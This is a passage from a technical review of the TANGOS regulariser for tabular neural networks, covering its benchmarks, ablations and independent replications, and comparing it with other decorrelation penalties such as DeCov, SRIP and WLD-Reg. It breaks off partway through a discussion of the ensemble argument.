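The paper calls the estimates standard deviations in one place and standard errors in another, so it isn't clear how strict this comparison is. If they are standard deviations of single runs, and each published score is an average over ten runs, then the uncertainty in each score is about a third of the estimate given. In that case, 13 of the 20 gaps would exceed the combined error.

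Small gaps can together be good evidence if most of them favour the same method, and the signed-rank test measures this. But changing the seed doesn't change which rows are in the test set. The heart-disease dataset has 270 rows, with only 54 used for testing, and another random split might have changed the ranking of the methods.

### How even was the contest?

TANGOS was tuned over six combinations of penalty weights, while L1, L2, dropout and input noise were each tuned over three settings. If the true performance of different settings follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best of three is expected to be about $0.85\sigma$ better than average, and the best of six about $1.27\sigma$ better. Tuning on validation data doesn't always find the best setting, so the actual advantage of having more settings would be smaller.

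The range of settings may matter more than their number. The main comparison used L2 weights of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. When Jeffares and colleagues later tuned a larger network, they searched from 0.001 down to 0.000001. If some of the 20 datasets needed an L2 weight below 0.001, the main comparison couldn't have found it.

TANGOS also combines two penalties, while each baseline was a single method. The elastic net would have been a closer match, since it combines L1 and L2 and also has two weights to tune. The paper mentions it as related work but doesn't test it.

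More importantly, the comparison includes no method that decorrelates something other than attributions, such as DeCov, which penalises correlated activations, or a penalty on similar weights. Even if TANGOS reliably beats L2, these experiments can't show whether the advantage comes from separating attributions or whether any method that makes hidden units less alike would work as well.

### Which of the two penalties helps?

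Jeffares and colleagues tested the two TANGOS penalties separately on six datasets. Lower numbers are again better:

| Dataset | Neither | Specialisation only | Orthogonalisation only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.073 | 0.074 | 0.072 | **0.070** |
| Credit | 0.463 | 0.447 | 0.370 | **0.363** |
| Hepatitis C | 0.332 | 0.384 | **0.207** | 0.219 |
| Bioconcentration | 0.334 | 0.310 | 0.269 | **0.247** |
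| Boston housing | 0.198 | 0.184 | 0.192 | **0.183** |
| Wine quality | 0.673 | 0.671 | 0.653 | **0.638** |

On the credit data, orthogonalisation alone gave 94% of the improvement from combining it with specialisation, compared with 75% on the bioconcentration data and 58% on wine quality. On hepatitis C, orthogonalisation did better without specialisation than with it. Specialisation alone made the network worse than the baseline on two datasets, by a wide margin on hepatitis C. Boston housing was the exception, since specialisation alone gave about 90% of the combined improvement.

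This suggests that reducing overlap matters more than shrinking attributions, at least with the weights tested. Using both penalties was best on five of the six datasets, but this version again had an advantage in tuning, with six settings compared with three for specialisation alone and two for orthogonalisation alone. Its search also couldn't turn specialisation off, because the smallest specialisation weight was 1, which is why the combination could lose to orthogonalisation alone on hepatitis C.

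The ablation table has no error estimates. If its results vary between seeds as much as those in the main experiment, adding specialisation to orthogonalisation made a clear difference only on the bioconcentration and wine data.

The ablation repeats the search for the full TANGOS method, so it is also an unplanned check on the main results. On Boston housing, TANGOS scored 0.166 in the main comparison, where L2 scored 0.183. In the ablation, TANGOS scored 0.183, which would have tied with L2.

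The paper suggests that the penalties complement each other. Without orthogonalisation, several specialised units may concentrate on the same features, and without specialisation, separate units may respond to irrelevant features. The ablation measured only prediction error, so it doesn't test this explanation.

### Combining TANGOS with other regularisers

Practitioners usually combine regularisers, so a new one is most useful if it improves on those they already use. Jeffares and colleagues paired TANGOS with each of the six other regularisers and reported that each pair did better, on average across the datasets, than the other regulariser alone. The following table shows the published test errors for four of the six, averaged over the ten datasets of each kind. Datasets with large errors affect these averages more.

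| Other regulariser | Regression alone | Regression with TANGOS | Classification alone | Classification with TANGOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.443 | 0.412 | 0.631 | 0.522 |
| L1 | 0.431 | 0.412 | 0.542 | 0.508 |
| L2 | 0.425 | 0.410 | 0.546 | 0.505 |
| Dropout | 0.429 | 0.416 | 0.600 | **0.499** |
| Input noise | 0.446 | **0.407** | 0.613 | 0.511 |

TANGOS lowered the error of L2 networks on 17 of the 20 datasets, L1 networks on 17, and dropout networks on 15.

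Adding another method to TANGOS mostly didn't help in regression. TANGOS alone averaged 0.412. Adding L1 or L2 barely changed this, and adding dropout made it slightly worse. In classification, all four additions helped. Dropout helped most, although on its own it had done worse than L1 and L2.

These experiments compare two regularisers with one, so some of the gain might come from adding any second method. Comparing TANGOS plus L2 with, say, dropout plus L2, with the same number of settings to search, would settle this, but the paper doesn't include that test.

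Earlier work suggests that combinations of regularisers would be strong competitors to TANGOS. In 2021, Kadra and colleagues studied simple fully connected networks on 40 classification datasets. Jeffares and colleagues cite that study's finding that a well-balanced "cocktail" of regularisers let these networks outperform boosted trees, which had long been the standard choice for tabular data. Boosted trees are series of decision trees in which each tree corrects the errors of those before it. TANGOS could be added to such a combination, but to be useful there it would have to improve a mixture that already works well.

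### Larger datasets

Regularisation usually helps most when data are scarce, so an advantage on 1,000 rows might disappear on a larger dataset. To check, Jeffares and colleagues used Dionis, a classification dataset with 416,188 examples. They trained a network with three hidden layers on 10%, 50% and 100% of the training portion (roughly 27,000, 133,000 and 266,000 examples).

The search was more even here, with three settings each for TANGOS and L2, and L2 weights as low as 0.0001. Averaged over six runs, TANGOS had higher test accuracy than both L2 and the unregularised network at all three sizes, though the paper shows the accuracies only in a graph. This result is good evidence that the benefit can persist with more data, but it comes from a single dataset.

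They also added TANGOS to the FT-Transformer, a network that converts each feature into a vector and combines the vectors using attention, the mechanism behind modern language models. The two test datasets, Jannis and Higgs, have 83,733 and 98,050 examples. XGBoost and CatBoost, two popular implementations of boosted trees, served as reference points. The accuracies, in percent, were:

| Model | Jannis, default | Jannis, tuned | Higgs, default | Higgs, tuned |
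|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-Transformer | 71.4 | 72.0 | 72.1 | 72.7 |
| FT-Transformer with TANGOS | 72.0 | 72.7 | 72.3 | 72.9 |
| XGBoost | 71.1 | 72.4 | 71.7 | 72.8 |
| CatBoost | 72.4 | 72.7 | 72.8 | 72.9 |

The gains range from 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points. On Jannis, they are several times larger than the standard deviation between runs, which was at most 0.2 points. On Higgs, they are about the same size as that deviation. Tuning used only ten rounds of random search, so luck in the search could also explain part of the gains. The results with default settings are easier to interpret because they involve no search, and they show nearly the same gains.

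With tuning, the TANGOS version matched CatBoost on both datasets. Jeffares and colleagues don't claim that it beats boosted trees, and they describe the benefit for this architecture as modest.

### An independent test on 300 datasets

*A Closer Look at Deep Learning Methods on Tabular Datasets* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger comparison, known as TALENT after its software toolbox. It covers 120 two-class datasets, 80 with more than two classes and 100 regression datasets, each with at least 500 rows. Ye, Liu and colleagues used an automated search to try 100 configurations of each method on each dataset, then trained the best one with 15 random seeds and averaged the results.

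TANGOS was one of the methods, and so was an ordinary fully connected network, or multilayer perceptron (MLP). The MLP did better in every category:

| Datasets | Average rank, TANGOS | Average rank, MLP | MLP significantly better | TANGOS significantly better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two classes | 15.2 | 13.8 | 30% | 19% |
| More than two classes | 14.6 | 11.9 | 41% | 18% |
| Regression | 14.0 | 12.9 | 45% | 16% |
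| All | 13.6 | 12.1 | 38% | 18% |

The ranks for all datasets include only the 26 methods that can do both classification and regression. TANGOS ranked 17th among these and the MLP ranked 12th. The last two columns come from a statistical test on each dataset across the 15 seeds. In total, the MLP was significantly better on 114 datasets and TANGOS on 53, with no significant difference on the other 133.

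TANGOS gave no general benefit in this study, but it did little harm. Ye and colleagues put it 0.21% below the MLP in relative performance over all tasks. The two methods' aggregate classification errors are almost identical, but TANGOS's aggregate regression error is about 4% higher, at 0.432 compared with 0.415.

This is hard to reconcile with the original results, where TANGOS beat the unregularised network on 19 of the 20 datasets. One likely reason is that the MLP in TALENT was a much stronger baseline. Ye and colleagues tuned it with a procedure from earlier work on tabular networks, which adjusts dropout, weight decay and other settings along with network size. Their MLP is therefore closer to a network with a well-chosen mix of standard regularisers than to the baseline in the TANGOS paper. Many other specialised methods also failed to beat it in their tests.

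The hyperparameter search may have worsened TANGOS's results. With both penalty weights close to zero, TANGOS is effectively an MLP, so a perfect search that allowed such small weights could hardly do worse than the MLP. But the two extra settings make good configurations harder to find in 100 attempts, and the configuration that does best on the validation data may not be best on the test data. Practitioners who can try only a limited number of configurations would face the same problem, so this is a real drawback of the method.

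The two studies also scored classification differently. Jeffares and colleagues used negative log-likelihood in their main comparison, while Ye and colleagues used accuracy. If regularisation raises the probability a network gives the correct one of two classes from 0.01 to 0.10, the prediction is still wrong and accuracy doesn't change, but the loss on that example falls from 4.6 to 2.3. A penalty that makes a network less overconfident can therefore look better in the first study than in the second. This difference can't explain the regression results, because both studies measured squared error there, although one took the square root.

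Dataset size is another possible reason, since most of the TALENT datasets have more than 1,000 rows and TANGOS could still help on smaller ones. But TANGOS helped in the Dionis experiment with hundreds of thousands of examples, which is evidence against a simple rule that it helps only on small datasets. Ye and colleagues have published their results for each dataset, so someone could compare the two methods on just the smallest ones.

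For choosing between regularisers, TALENT deserves more weight than the original comparison. It is independent of TANGOS, covers 15 times as many datasets and uses a far more thorough search. But it doesn't isolate the penalty's effect, because each method was tuned separately and the resulting networks could also differ in size or learning rate. Adding TANGOS to each tuned MLP without changing anything else would answer the question more directly.

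### Suspiciously low scores on gene-expression data

Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark results, lists very poor scores for the method of Jeffares and colleagues on gene-expression data. These datasets record the activity of thousands of genes in perhaps a hundred patients, so overfitting is a severe problem, and a regulariser that encourages units to use few features might be expected to do well on them.

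The scores probably come from a benchmark in *GOTabPFN* (Habib, Ahamed and colleagues, 2026), which studies datasets with many features and few samples. Wizwand lists an average rank of 36.75 for TANGOS on a group of "HDLSS" datasets, and *GOTabPFN* uses the same abbreviation for high-dimensional, low-sample-size data.

Results for ordinary networks on the same datasets appear in *TabPFN Unleashed* (2025). That paper also tested TabM, a network that behaves like a group of MLPs sharing most of their weights. The accuracies, in percent, are:

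| Dataset | MLP | TabM | TANGOS, from Wizwand |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLAML | 95.6 | 92.0 | 50.1 |
| Prostate_GE | 87.0 | 90.2 | 65.5 |
| GLI_85 | 85.5 | 79.2 | 64.8 |
| TOX_171 | 88.2 | 87.8 | 68.5 |
| SMK_CAN_187 | 66.8 | 67.0 | 32.7 |

The splits and tuning probably differ between the two sources, but that would hardly explain a drop from 96% to 50%. The last row is especially odd because the network gets only a third of the cases right. Random guessing would get about half right, since SMK_CAN_187 has two classes of similar size, smokers with and without lung cancer. Either the network learned something that reverses on the test data, or there was a mistake in the experiment.

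A badly scaled penalty could cause some of the damage. The specialisation penalty sums attributions over all features without dividing by the number of features. If attributions average 0.01 in absolute value, their L1 norm over 10,000 features is 100. Even with a weight of 1, the smallest in the original search, the penalty would add 100 to the loss, while random guessing between two classes gives a loss of only 0.69. Training would mostly shrink the attributions towards zero, and the network would learn little about the patients. This could reduce accuracy to chance, but it doesn't explain scores far below chance.

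These numbers are therefore poor evidence about how TANGOS performs with suitable settings. They do suggest rescaling the specialisation weight before applying the method to thousands of features.

### Stronger tabular models in 2026

Since TANGOS appeared in 2023, other changes to simple networks have brought larger and more consistent gains. RealMLP, an MLP with carefully chosen components, encodings and training techniques, had the best average rank in TALENT among methods that handle both classification and regression. Ye and colleagues report that RealMLP improved on the plain MLP by 1.02% in relative terms, while TANGOS did 0.21% worse.

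TabM makes a network's parts complementary by producing several predictions inside one model, without penalising the attributions of hidden units. An ensemble averages the predictions of several models, which cancels some of their individual errors. A full ensemble of networks takes a lot of compute, but much less if the networks share most of their weights. In *TabM* (2024), an MLP with an existing weight-sharing technique outperformed the FT-Transformer while being simpler and more efficient.

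The larger change has come from tabular foundation models such as TabPFN and TabICL, which are pretrained on many datasets, often synthetic ones. For a new table, they take the labelled rows as part of their input and predict the missing labels, usually without further training. According to *TabPFN-Wide* (2025), TabPFN and TabICL were already leading tabular prediction benchmarks.

Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning*, a 2026 leaderboard, shows the same order. A tuned ensemble based on TabPFN-2.5 is rated 1600, and TabICLv2 with default settings is rated 1596. The best network trained from scratch is RealMLP, rated 1513 after tuning and ensembling, and TabM is two places below it.

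Foundation models have also improved on the gene-expression datasets. Habib and colleagues compress larger tables before giving them to TabPFN-2.5, which they note was designed for tables with up to about 2,000 features. Other developers have adapted the models themselves. *TabOmics* (2026) includes results for two models of its own, TabPFN-3.5 and TabPFN-Wide, measured by the area under the ROC curve. This is the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. The models scored 0.989 to 0.998 on ALLAML and 0.739 to 0.769 on SMK_CAN_187.

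*When trees still beat tabular foundation models* gives a rule of thumb, based on benchmark results, for choosing a classification model. It recommends foundation models for datasets with fewer than 44,000 rows and few categorical features. It recommends boosted trees for smaller datasets with many categorical features and for larger two-class problems, and tuned neural networks for large datasets with many classes or very uneven class sizes.

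By this rule, foundation models are now a better choice for many datasets of the size on which TANGOS showed its clearest gains. Penalties on networks trained from scratch are more promising for large problems with many classes, such as Dionis. The relevant baseline there would be a tuned RealMLP or TabM, and the experiment would add TANGOS to one of them.

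## How do penalties on correlated activations and weights compare?

DeCov penalises hidden units whose activations vary together, and several other methods penalise units with similar weights. Both approaches have lowered test error in image classifiers, but neither has reliably beaten dropout. The gains are also hard to attribute to decorrelation alone, because many of these penalties have other effects, such as changing the size of the weights.

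### The DeCov penalty

DeCov acts on one or more chosen hidden layers, usually fully connected ones near the output. For each batch, it computes the activation covariance $C_{ij}$ of every pair of units in the layer and arranges the results in a matrix $C$. The diagonal entries are the units' own variances. The loss is half the sum of the squares of all the other entries:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DeCov}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\|C\|_F^2 - \|\mathrm{diag}(C)\|_2^2\right) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i \neq j} C_{ij}^2.$$

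Cogswell and colleagues left out the diagonal because they saw no reason to stop a single unit from varying. Leaving it out had little effect in small networks but made training larger ones more stable.

The gradient for unit $a$ on example $m$ is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{DeCov}}}{\partial h_a^m} = \frac{2}{N}\sum_{j \neq a} C_{aj}\,(h_j^m - \mu_j).$$

The published formula omits the factor of 2, which affects only the choice of penalty weight. Each term multiplies a covariance by how far unit $j$'s activation on this example is from its average, which Cogswell and colleagues call importance. The penalty therefore pushes unit $a$ hardest on examples where a unit correlated with it is unusually active.

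Suppose unit $a$ has activations of 3, 1, 0 and 0 on four examples, and unit $b$ has 4, 0, 0 and 0. Both average 1, and their covariance is 2. The penalty's gradient with respect to $a$'s activations is 3 on the first example and −1 on each of the others. If training could move the activations directly, a step of 0.1 would change them to 2.7, 1.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and the covariance would fall to 1.7. In practice, training can change the activations only by changing the weights of this layer and all earlier ones.

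Laakom, Raitoharju and colleagues (2023) point out in *WLD-Reg* that DeCov has the same weakness as the specialisation penalty in TANGOS. Halving every activation divides the DeCov loss by 16, even though the next layer can compensate by doubling its weights.

### DeCov's results on images

Cogswell and colleagues tested DeCov on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of 60,000 small photographs with 10 and 100 classes. The accuracies, in percent, were:

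| Method | CIFAR-10, training | CIFAR-10, test | CIFAR-100, training | CIFAR-100, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100.0 | 75.2 | 99.8 | 38.5 |
| Dropout | 99.1 | 77.5 | 87.4 | 43.6 |
| DeCov | 88.8 | 79.7 | 77.9 | 40.3 |
| Both | 87.8 | **79.8** | 72.5 | **45.1** |

On CIFAR-10, DeCov clearly beat dropout, and adding dropout to it made almost no difference. The best L2 penalty reached only 75.3% accuracy, so DeCov's gain didn't come simply from shrinking the weights. In a larger network, DeCov again beat dropout, 81.6% to 79.9%. These scores are now mainly of historical interest, since image networks had passed 96% on CIFAR-10 by 2018.

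On CIFAR-100, DeCov had a smaller gap between training and test accuracy than dropout (38 points compared with 44), but its test accuracy was lower. On CIFAR-10, DeCov reduced the gap by 15.7 points, of which 11.2 came from lower training accuracy and 4.5 from higher test accuracy.

The pattern was similar on ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes. With AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, dropout alone usually had the best validation accuracy, a couple of points ahead of DeCov on larger images and level with it on the smallest. With the Network in Network architecture, DeCov cut the gap from 13.0 to 9.5 points but raised validation accuracy only from 58.7% to 58.9%, while dropout reached 59.0%.

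DeCov always reduced the gap and did better than no regulariser, but it was not a dependable replacement for dropout. When Cogswell and colleagues added it to networks they had already trained with dropout, accuracy stayed the same or fell slightly. They suggest that DeCov may work against the activations that dropout produces. Dropout itself lowers activation covariance, although it has the opposite effect on attributions.

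### A false correlation between two digits

Cogswell and colleagues also designed a task where decorrelation should help. Each image shows two handwritten digits side by side, and the network must identify both. In the training data, a left digit from 0 to 4 always comes with a right digit from 5 to 9, while a left digit from 5 to 9 can come with any right digit. The test data have no such link. Both predictions use the same 500 hidden units, so the network can learn to use one digit as a clue to the other.

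| Method | Left digit, test accuracy (%) | Right digit, test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 97.94 | 96.75 |
| Best L2 penalty | 97.86 | 96.21 |
| Dropout | 98.45 | 97.39 |
| DeCov | **98.74** | **97.99** |
| Both | 98.59 | 97.81 |

DeCov was best on both digits. It beat dropout by 0.6 points on the right digit, which is more strongly biased in the training data, and by 0.3 points on the left. Cogswell and colleagues take this difference as evidence that DeCov corrects best for the false correlation.

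The evidence is weaker than it looks, because error rates without DeCov were also higher on the right digit. DeCov cut the error rate by 38% on the right digit and 39% on the left compared with no regulariser, and by 23% and 19% respectively compared with dropout.

The right digits are also unevenly distributed in training. Each digit from 0 to 4 makes up 5% of them and each digit from 5 to 9 makes up 15%, while the left digits are evenly balanced. Under the false link, knowing either digit reduces uncertainty about the other by the same amount, so the extra errors on the right may come from the uneven class sizes. The experiment shows that DeCov improves generalisation on this task, but not that it does so by removing the false link.

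### Orthogonal weights

A penalty on weights needs no batch statistics. Let $W$ be a layer's weight matrix, with one column of incoming weights for each unit. The simplest penalty tested by Bansal, Chen and Wang (2018), in *Can We Gain More from Orthogonality Regularizations in Training Deep CNNs?*, is soft orthogonality:

$$\lambda\|W^\top W - I\|_F^2.$$

The off-diagonal entries of $W^\top W$ are inner products between the weight vectors of different units, and the diagonal entries are the squared lengths of those vectors. The penalty is zero only if all the vectors are at right angles to each other and have length 1.

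Orthogonal weights don't guarantee uncorrelated activations. Before the ReLU, the covariance of two units is $w_i^\top \Sigma\, w_j$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the layer's inputs. In the thermometer example, the units with orthogonal weight vectors had a covariance of 0.9. The units with weight vectors (1, 0) and (−0.9, 1) had zero covariance, but their orthogonality penalty would be about 2.3 (with $\lambda = 1$).

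Soft orthogonality has the same limit as the orthogonalisation penalty in TANGOS: it can't reach zero when a layer has more units than inputs. Bansal and colleagues therefore proposed several alternatives, of which the most successful was SRIP:

$$\lambda\,\sigma(W^\top W - I),$$

where $\sigma$ is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. The same objection applies to SRIP, though. With more units than inputs, $\sigma$ can't fall below 1, and even a matrix of zeros reaches that minimum.

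SRIP nevertheless did well in deep convolutional networks, where most layers have more inputs per unit than units. The test errors, in percent, were:

| Network | CIFAR-10, original | CIFAR-10, SRIP | CIFAR-100, original | CIFAR-100, SRIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | 7.04 | 6.55 | 25.42 | 25.14 |
| Wide ResNet | 4.16 | 3.60 | 20.50 | 18.19 |
| ResNeXt | 3.70 | 3.48 | 18.53 | 16.99 |

On ImageNet, SRIP reduced the top-5 error (the share of images whose correct class is not among the five highest-ranked classes) from 9.84% to 8.32% for a 34-layer ResNet, but only from 7.02% to 6.87% for a 50-layer one. The original networks used L2 weight decay, so the comparison is with L2 at its usual setting. Training time per batch hardly changed.

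Bansal and colleagues got their best results by using a schedule for the penalties. They found that using an orthogonality penalty and L2 together throughout training hurt the final accuracy, so they started with a strong orthogonality penalty and almost no L2, then reduced the orthogonality penalty in steps and removed it after 120 passes through the data. Without this schedule, the Wide ResNet's error with SRIP was 0.33 points higher on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 points higher on CIFAR-100, but still lower than the original network's.

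The penalty helped most early in training and sometimes did slight harm near the end. This suggests that orthogonality mainly makes the network easier to train. Bansal and colleagues argue that orthogonal weights have this effect because they keep activations from growing as they pass through many layers. The penalty controls the length of the weight vectors as well as their angles, so the results can't show how much of the gain comes from making units less alike.

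### Leaving negative correlations alone

OrthoReg, from Rodríguez, Gonzàlez and colleagues (2016), in *Regularizing CNNs with Locally Constrained Decorrelations*, penalises only the angles between weight vectors. Its first version sums the squared cosines over all pairs of units, so it treats opposite vectors as harshly as identical ones. The second version replaces the squared cosine with

$$\log\left(1 + e^{\lambda(\cos(w_i, w_j) - 1)}\right),$$

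with $\lambda$ set to about 10. The slope of this function with respect to the cosine is 4.8 at a cosine of 0.99, 0.07 at 0.5 and practically zero below 0. It therefore pushes hardest on near-copies and leaves negatively correlated weights alone.

In a ReLU network, there is a good reason to exempt opposite weight vectors from the penalty. If two units have weights $w$ and $-w$ and no bias, they are never both active on the same input, so neither duplicates the other. Rodríguez and colleagues also argue that opposite vectors interfere with each other when a penalty tries to spread all the vectors out. In their test on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the version that exempts opposite vectors had lower error than the version that penalises them.

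In a small convolutional network on MNIST, OrthoReg cut the error from 0.92% to 0.75%, while dropout alone cut it to 0.70%. Using both gave 0.66%, but this improvement over dropout alone is about the size of the reported uncertainty (0.03 points). Gains were also small on Wide ResNets that already used weight decay, dropout and batch normalisation. The error fell from 3.89% to 3.69% on CIFAR-10 and from 18.85% to 18.56% on CIFAR-100.

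The main advantage of penalising correlated weights is that it takes less computation than penalising correlated activations. For a 110-layer ResNet and a batch of 128, Rodríguez and colleagues counted 65 billion operations for the network itself, 340 million for OrthoReg, which penalises weights, and 340 trillion for DeCov, which penalises activations. A convolutional layer uses the same few weights at every position in an image but produces a separate activation at each one, so comparing activations takes far more computation. The advantage is much smaller in a fully connected network, where they counted 9.7 billion operations for OrthoReg and 52 billion for DeCov.

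### Weight correlation

Jin and colleagues derived their penalty from a theoretical bound on the difference between training and test loss. The bound is of a type called PAC-Bayes, which gets tighter when the probability distribution of the weights after training stays close to one chosen beforehand. They assume both distributions are Gaussian and that every pair of units in a layer has the same correlation $\rho$, for which they use the average absolute cosine similarity of the weights. For $n$ units with $m$ inputs each, the correlation then adds the following term to the distance between the distributions:

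$$g = -(n-1)\,m\ln(1-\rho) - m\ln\bigl(1+(n-1)\rho\bigr).$$

With two units, this simplifies to $-m\ln(1-\rho^2)$, which is zero when $\rho = 0$ and grows without limit as $\rho$ approaches 1. The training penalty is $g$ summed over the layers and multiplied by a constant.

A tighter bound on the error doesn't guarantee a lower error, so the experiments matter more. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, the penalty reduced the error of four networks by 0.2 to 0.8 points, with a stated uncertainty of 0.5 points for each result. On MNIST, one network's error fell from 4.1% to 3.5%, but another's rose from 1.4% to 1.6%. In a third, the penalty cut the average weight correlation from 0.39 to 0.16, but the error stayed at 1.6%.

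These networks were also unusually weak, with errors of around 40% to 50% on CIFAR-10. Jin and colleagues narrowed the convolutional networks to save computation. Their main results compare each network only with a version without the penalty, so they don't show whether L2 or dropout would have helped as much.

Jin and colleagues also tested whether weight correlation predicts which of nine standard networks generalises best. Weight correlation alone ordered 24 of the 36 pairs of networks correctly, the same number as an existing PAC-Bayes measure. Combining the two ordered 29 correctly. This is some evidence that weight correlation is associated with generalisation, but the networks differ in many other ways.

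An earlier analysis, *On the Generalization Error Bounds of Neural Networks* (2015), concluded that the error can be low if the level of diversity, meaning how far apart the weight vectors are spread, is "set appropriately", so maximum diversity isn't necessarily best.

### Penalising only the strongest correlations

Ballester, Casacuberta and Escalera (2023), in *Decorrelating neurons using persistence*, argue that removing all correlation could do harm, because it would constrain the weights heavily and because research on brains suggests that some redundancy is useful for computation. Their method reduces only some of the highest correlations between activations.

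It treats the neurons as points and sets the distance between two of them to $1 - |\text{correlation}|$. It then builds a minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the points with the smallest total distance. One way to build such a tree is to add links from the strongest correlation downwards, skipping any link between neurons that the tree already connects. For 1,000 neurons, the tree links 999 of the 499,500 pairs. The first version of the penalty increases the sum of the distances in the tree. The second increases their average and makes them more equal. In both versions, the tree can link neurons in different layers.

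The experiments covered three fully connected networks on MNIST and eight convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. The average test accuracies on the eight CIFAR-10 networks were:

| Penalty | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 67.9 |
| L1 | 68.0 |
| L2 | 68.2 |
| All correlations | 68.2 |
| Strongest correlations, first version | 69.2 |
| Strongest correlations, second version | **69.5** |

Penalising every correlation did no better than L2, while both selective versions gained about another percentage point. Across all 11 networks, the second selective version was significantly better than penalising every correlation (p = 0.036), but the first was not (p = 0.159). Neither selective version was significantly better than L2 (p = 0.38 and 0.12).

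The MNIST results deserve less weight because Ballester and colleagues' networks probably hadn't trained properly. Without a penalty, one network reached only 63.6% accuracy and another, trained with dropout, only 50.1%. Rodríguez and colleagues' unregularised network of the same general type got more than 98% of its validation images right. The improvements on MNIST may therefore have little to do with overfitting.

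Calculating all the correlations in the CIFAR-10 networks required too much compute, so Ballester and colleagues used only the 0.5% most active neurons in each hidden layer and the whole output layer. The comparison with penalising all correlations used the same sample, so it doesn't show the effect of removing correlation throughout a network.

### Diversity within a layer

WLD-Reg, the method of Laakom and colleagues, penalises pairs of units whose activations are close in value. The similarity of units $i$ and $j$ over $N$ examples is

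$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} e^{-\gamma|h_i^n - h_j^n|}.$$

One version adds up the similarities of all pairs. Two others use the determinant of the similarity matrix, which measures the diversity of the whole set of units. Comparing units only in pairs can miss redundancy. For example, if a third unit always equals the sum of two independent ones, it adds no new information, though its correlation with each of them is only about 0.71.

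The network could lower this penalty by scaling up all its activations, which moves them further apart. This is the reverse of the problem with DeCov. Laakom and colleagues prevent it with a second penalty on the squared activations. The similarity measure can still miss redundant units, because their activations can be far apart in value. For example, if two active units are identical except that their biases differ by 5, their activations are perfectly correlated, but with $\gamma = 1$ their similarity is below 0.01.

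On CIFAR-10, the best version lowered the error of a ResNeXt by 0.65 points compared with ordinary training and by 0.54 points compared with DeCov. All the networks used weight decay. The search for settings favoured the new method, allowing up to 32 combinations of its three settings but only four weights for DeCov. On ImageNet, all three versions again beat DeCov, and the best gains over ordinary training were between 0.5 and 0.75 points for several networks. The penalty acted only on the last hidden layer and added less than 0.5% to a ResNet-50's training time, so an activation penalty confined to one narrow layer can add little training time.

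The ImageNet experiments also included four penalties on weight diversity, one of them from Rodríguez and colleagues. These penalties didn't always help and sometimes increased the error. This seems to conflict with Bansal and colleagues' results on the same dataset, but Laakom and colleagues used fixed penalty coefficients and didn't test SRIP with its schedule. Tuning may therefore explain the difference.

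Zhang, Hou and colleagues (2020), in *Redundancy of Hidden Layers in Deep Learning*, combined a standard measure of diversity among hidden units with a term that depends on the labels. They report that the resulting penalty reduced both overfitting and generalisation error.

### Decorrelation and grokking

In August 2026, *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* tested decorrelation in a different setting: grokking, in which a network fits its training data perfectly but generalises only much later. The study tested different combinations of seven mechanisms in a network with 1,000 hidden units, running each combination 20 times.

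One mechanism penalised the average squared correlation between units' activations. Correlation, unlike covariance, doesn't depend on the size of the activations. Two other mechanisms, homeostasis and structural plasticity, mattered most. Homeostasis adjusts each unit's threshold so that the unit is active on about 12% of examples, and structural plasticity keeps only the largest weights.

In the first task, the input is a list of 40 numbers, each 1 or −1, and the answer is the product of the first three. The unmodified network took 137 passes through the data to reach perfect test accuracy. The network with all seven mechanisms took 18, and removing decorrelation and one other mechanism reduced this to 17.

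Two other combinations give a more direct test. The average absolute correlation between units was 0.12 with every mechanism except homeostasis, and 0.26 without the decorrelation penalty. Both versions needed 35 passes to reach perfect test accuracy, so halving the correlation didn't make the network generalise sooner. The penalty also left more units permanently inactive, 47% compared with 27%.

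The second task was to separate four noisy clusters of points, with some of the training labels wrong. Test accuracy never reached 90% with decorrelation alone or with none of the mechanisms. In a network that did generalise, the penalty lowered the average correlation only from 0.139 to 0.137, so this task provides little evidence about stronger decorrelation. The penalty was small by design, because its weight of 0.002 meant it could add at most 0.002 to the loss.

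### Comparing the methods

| Method | What it penalises | Needs data? | Added cost | Result against dropout or L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeCov | Covariance between activations | Yes | Grows with the square of layer width | Beat L2 on CIFAR-10; beat dropout there but not on CIFAR-100 |
| SRIP | Weights that are not orthogonal | No | Almost none | Lower error than standard L2 weight decay |
| OrthoReg | Weight vectors less than 90° apart | No | Small in convolutional networks | Worse than dropout alone on MNIST; small gains when added to both |
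| Weight correlation | Average cosine similarity of weights | No | More complex gradients | Not compared in the main results |
| Persistence | Strongest correlations between activations | Yes | High; large networks need sampling | Higher average accuracy than L2, but not significantly |
| WLD-Reg | Activations that are close in value | Yes | Under 0.5% on one layer of ResNet-50 | Lower error than weight decay alone |
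| Correlation loss in the grokking study | Squared correlation between activations | Yes | Grows with the square of layer width | No clear benefit on top of weight decay |

None of these comparisons includes TANGOS or another penalty on the attributions of hidden units. Bansal and colleagues came closest by comparing SRIP with a penalty on the Jacobian of the whole network, which contains the attributions of the network's outputs. Earlier researchers had used that penalty to reduce the CIFAR-10 error of a smaller Wide ResNet from 6.66% to 5.68%, and SRIP reached 4.28% on the same architecture. But Bansal and colleagues don't give the error of their own network without SRIP, so other differences in training could explain part of the gap.

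A direct test would be to train the same networks with TANGOS and with DeCov, search the same number of settings for each method, and measure attribution overlap, activation covariance and held-out error in each network.

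## Why would less overlap between neurons improve generalisation?

Jeffares and colleagues explain the gains from TANGOS by treating the last hidden layer as an ensemble in which each unit is a weak predictor. Units that respond to different features should make different errors, which partly cancel when the output layer combines them. The formula behind this argument is correct, but it holds for good and bad networks alike, so it can't show that less overlap causes better generalisation.

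### The ensemble argument

The argument has four steps:

1. The network's output is a weighted sum of the last hidden activations, $f = \sum_k \alpha_k h_k$, so each unit is a predictor with weight $\alpha_k$.
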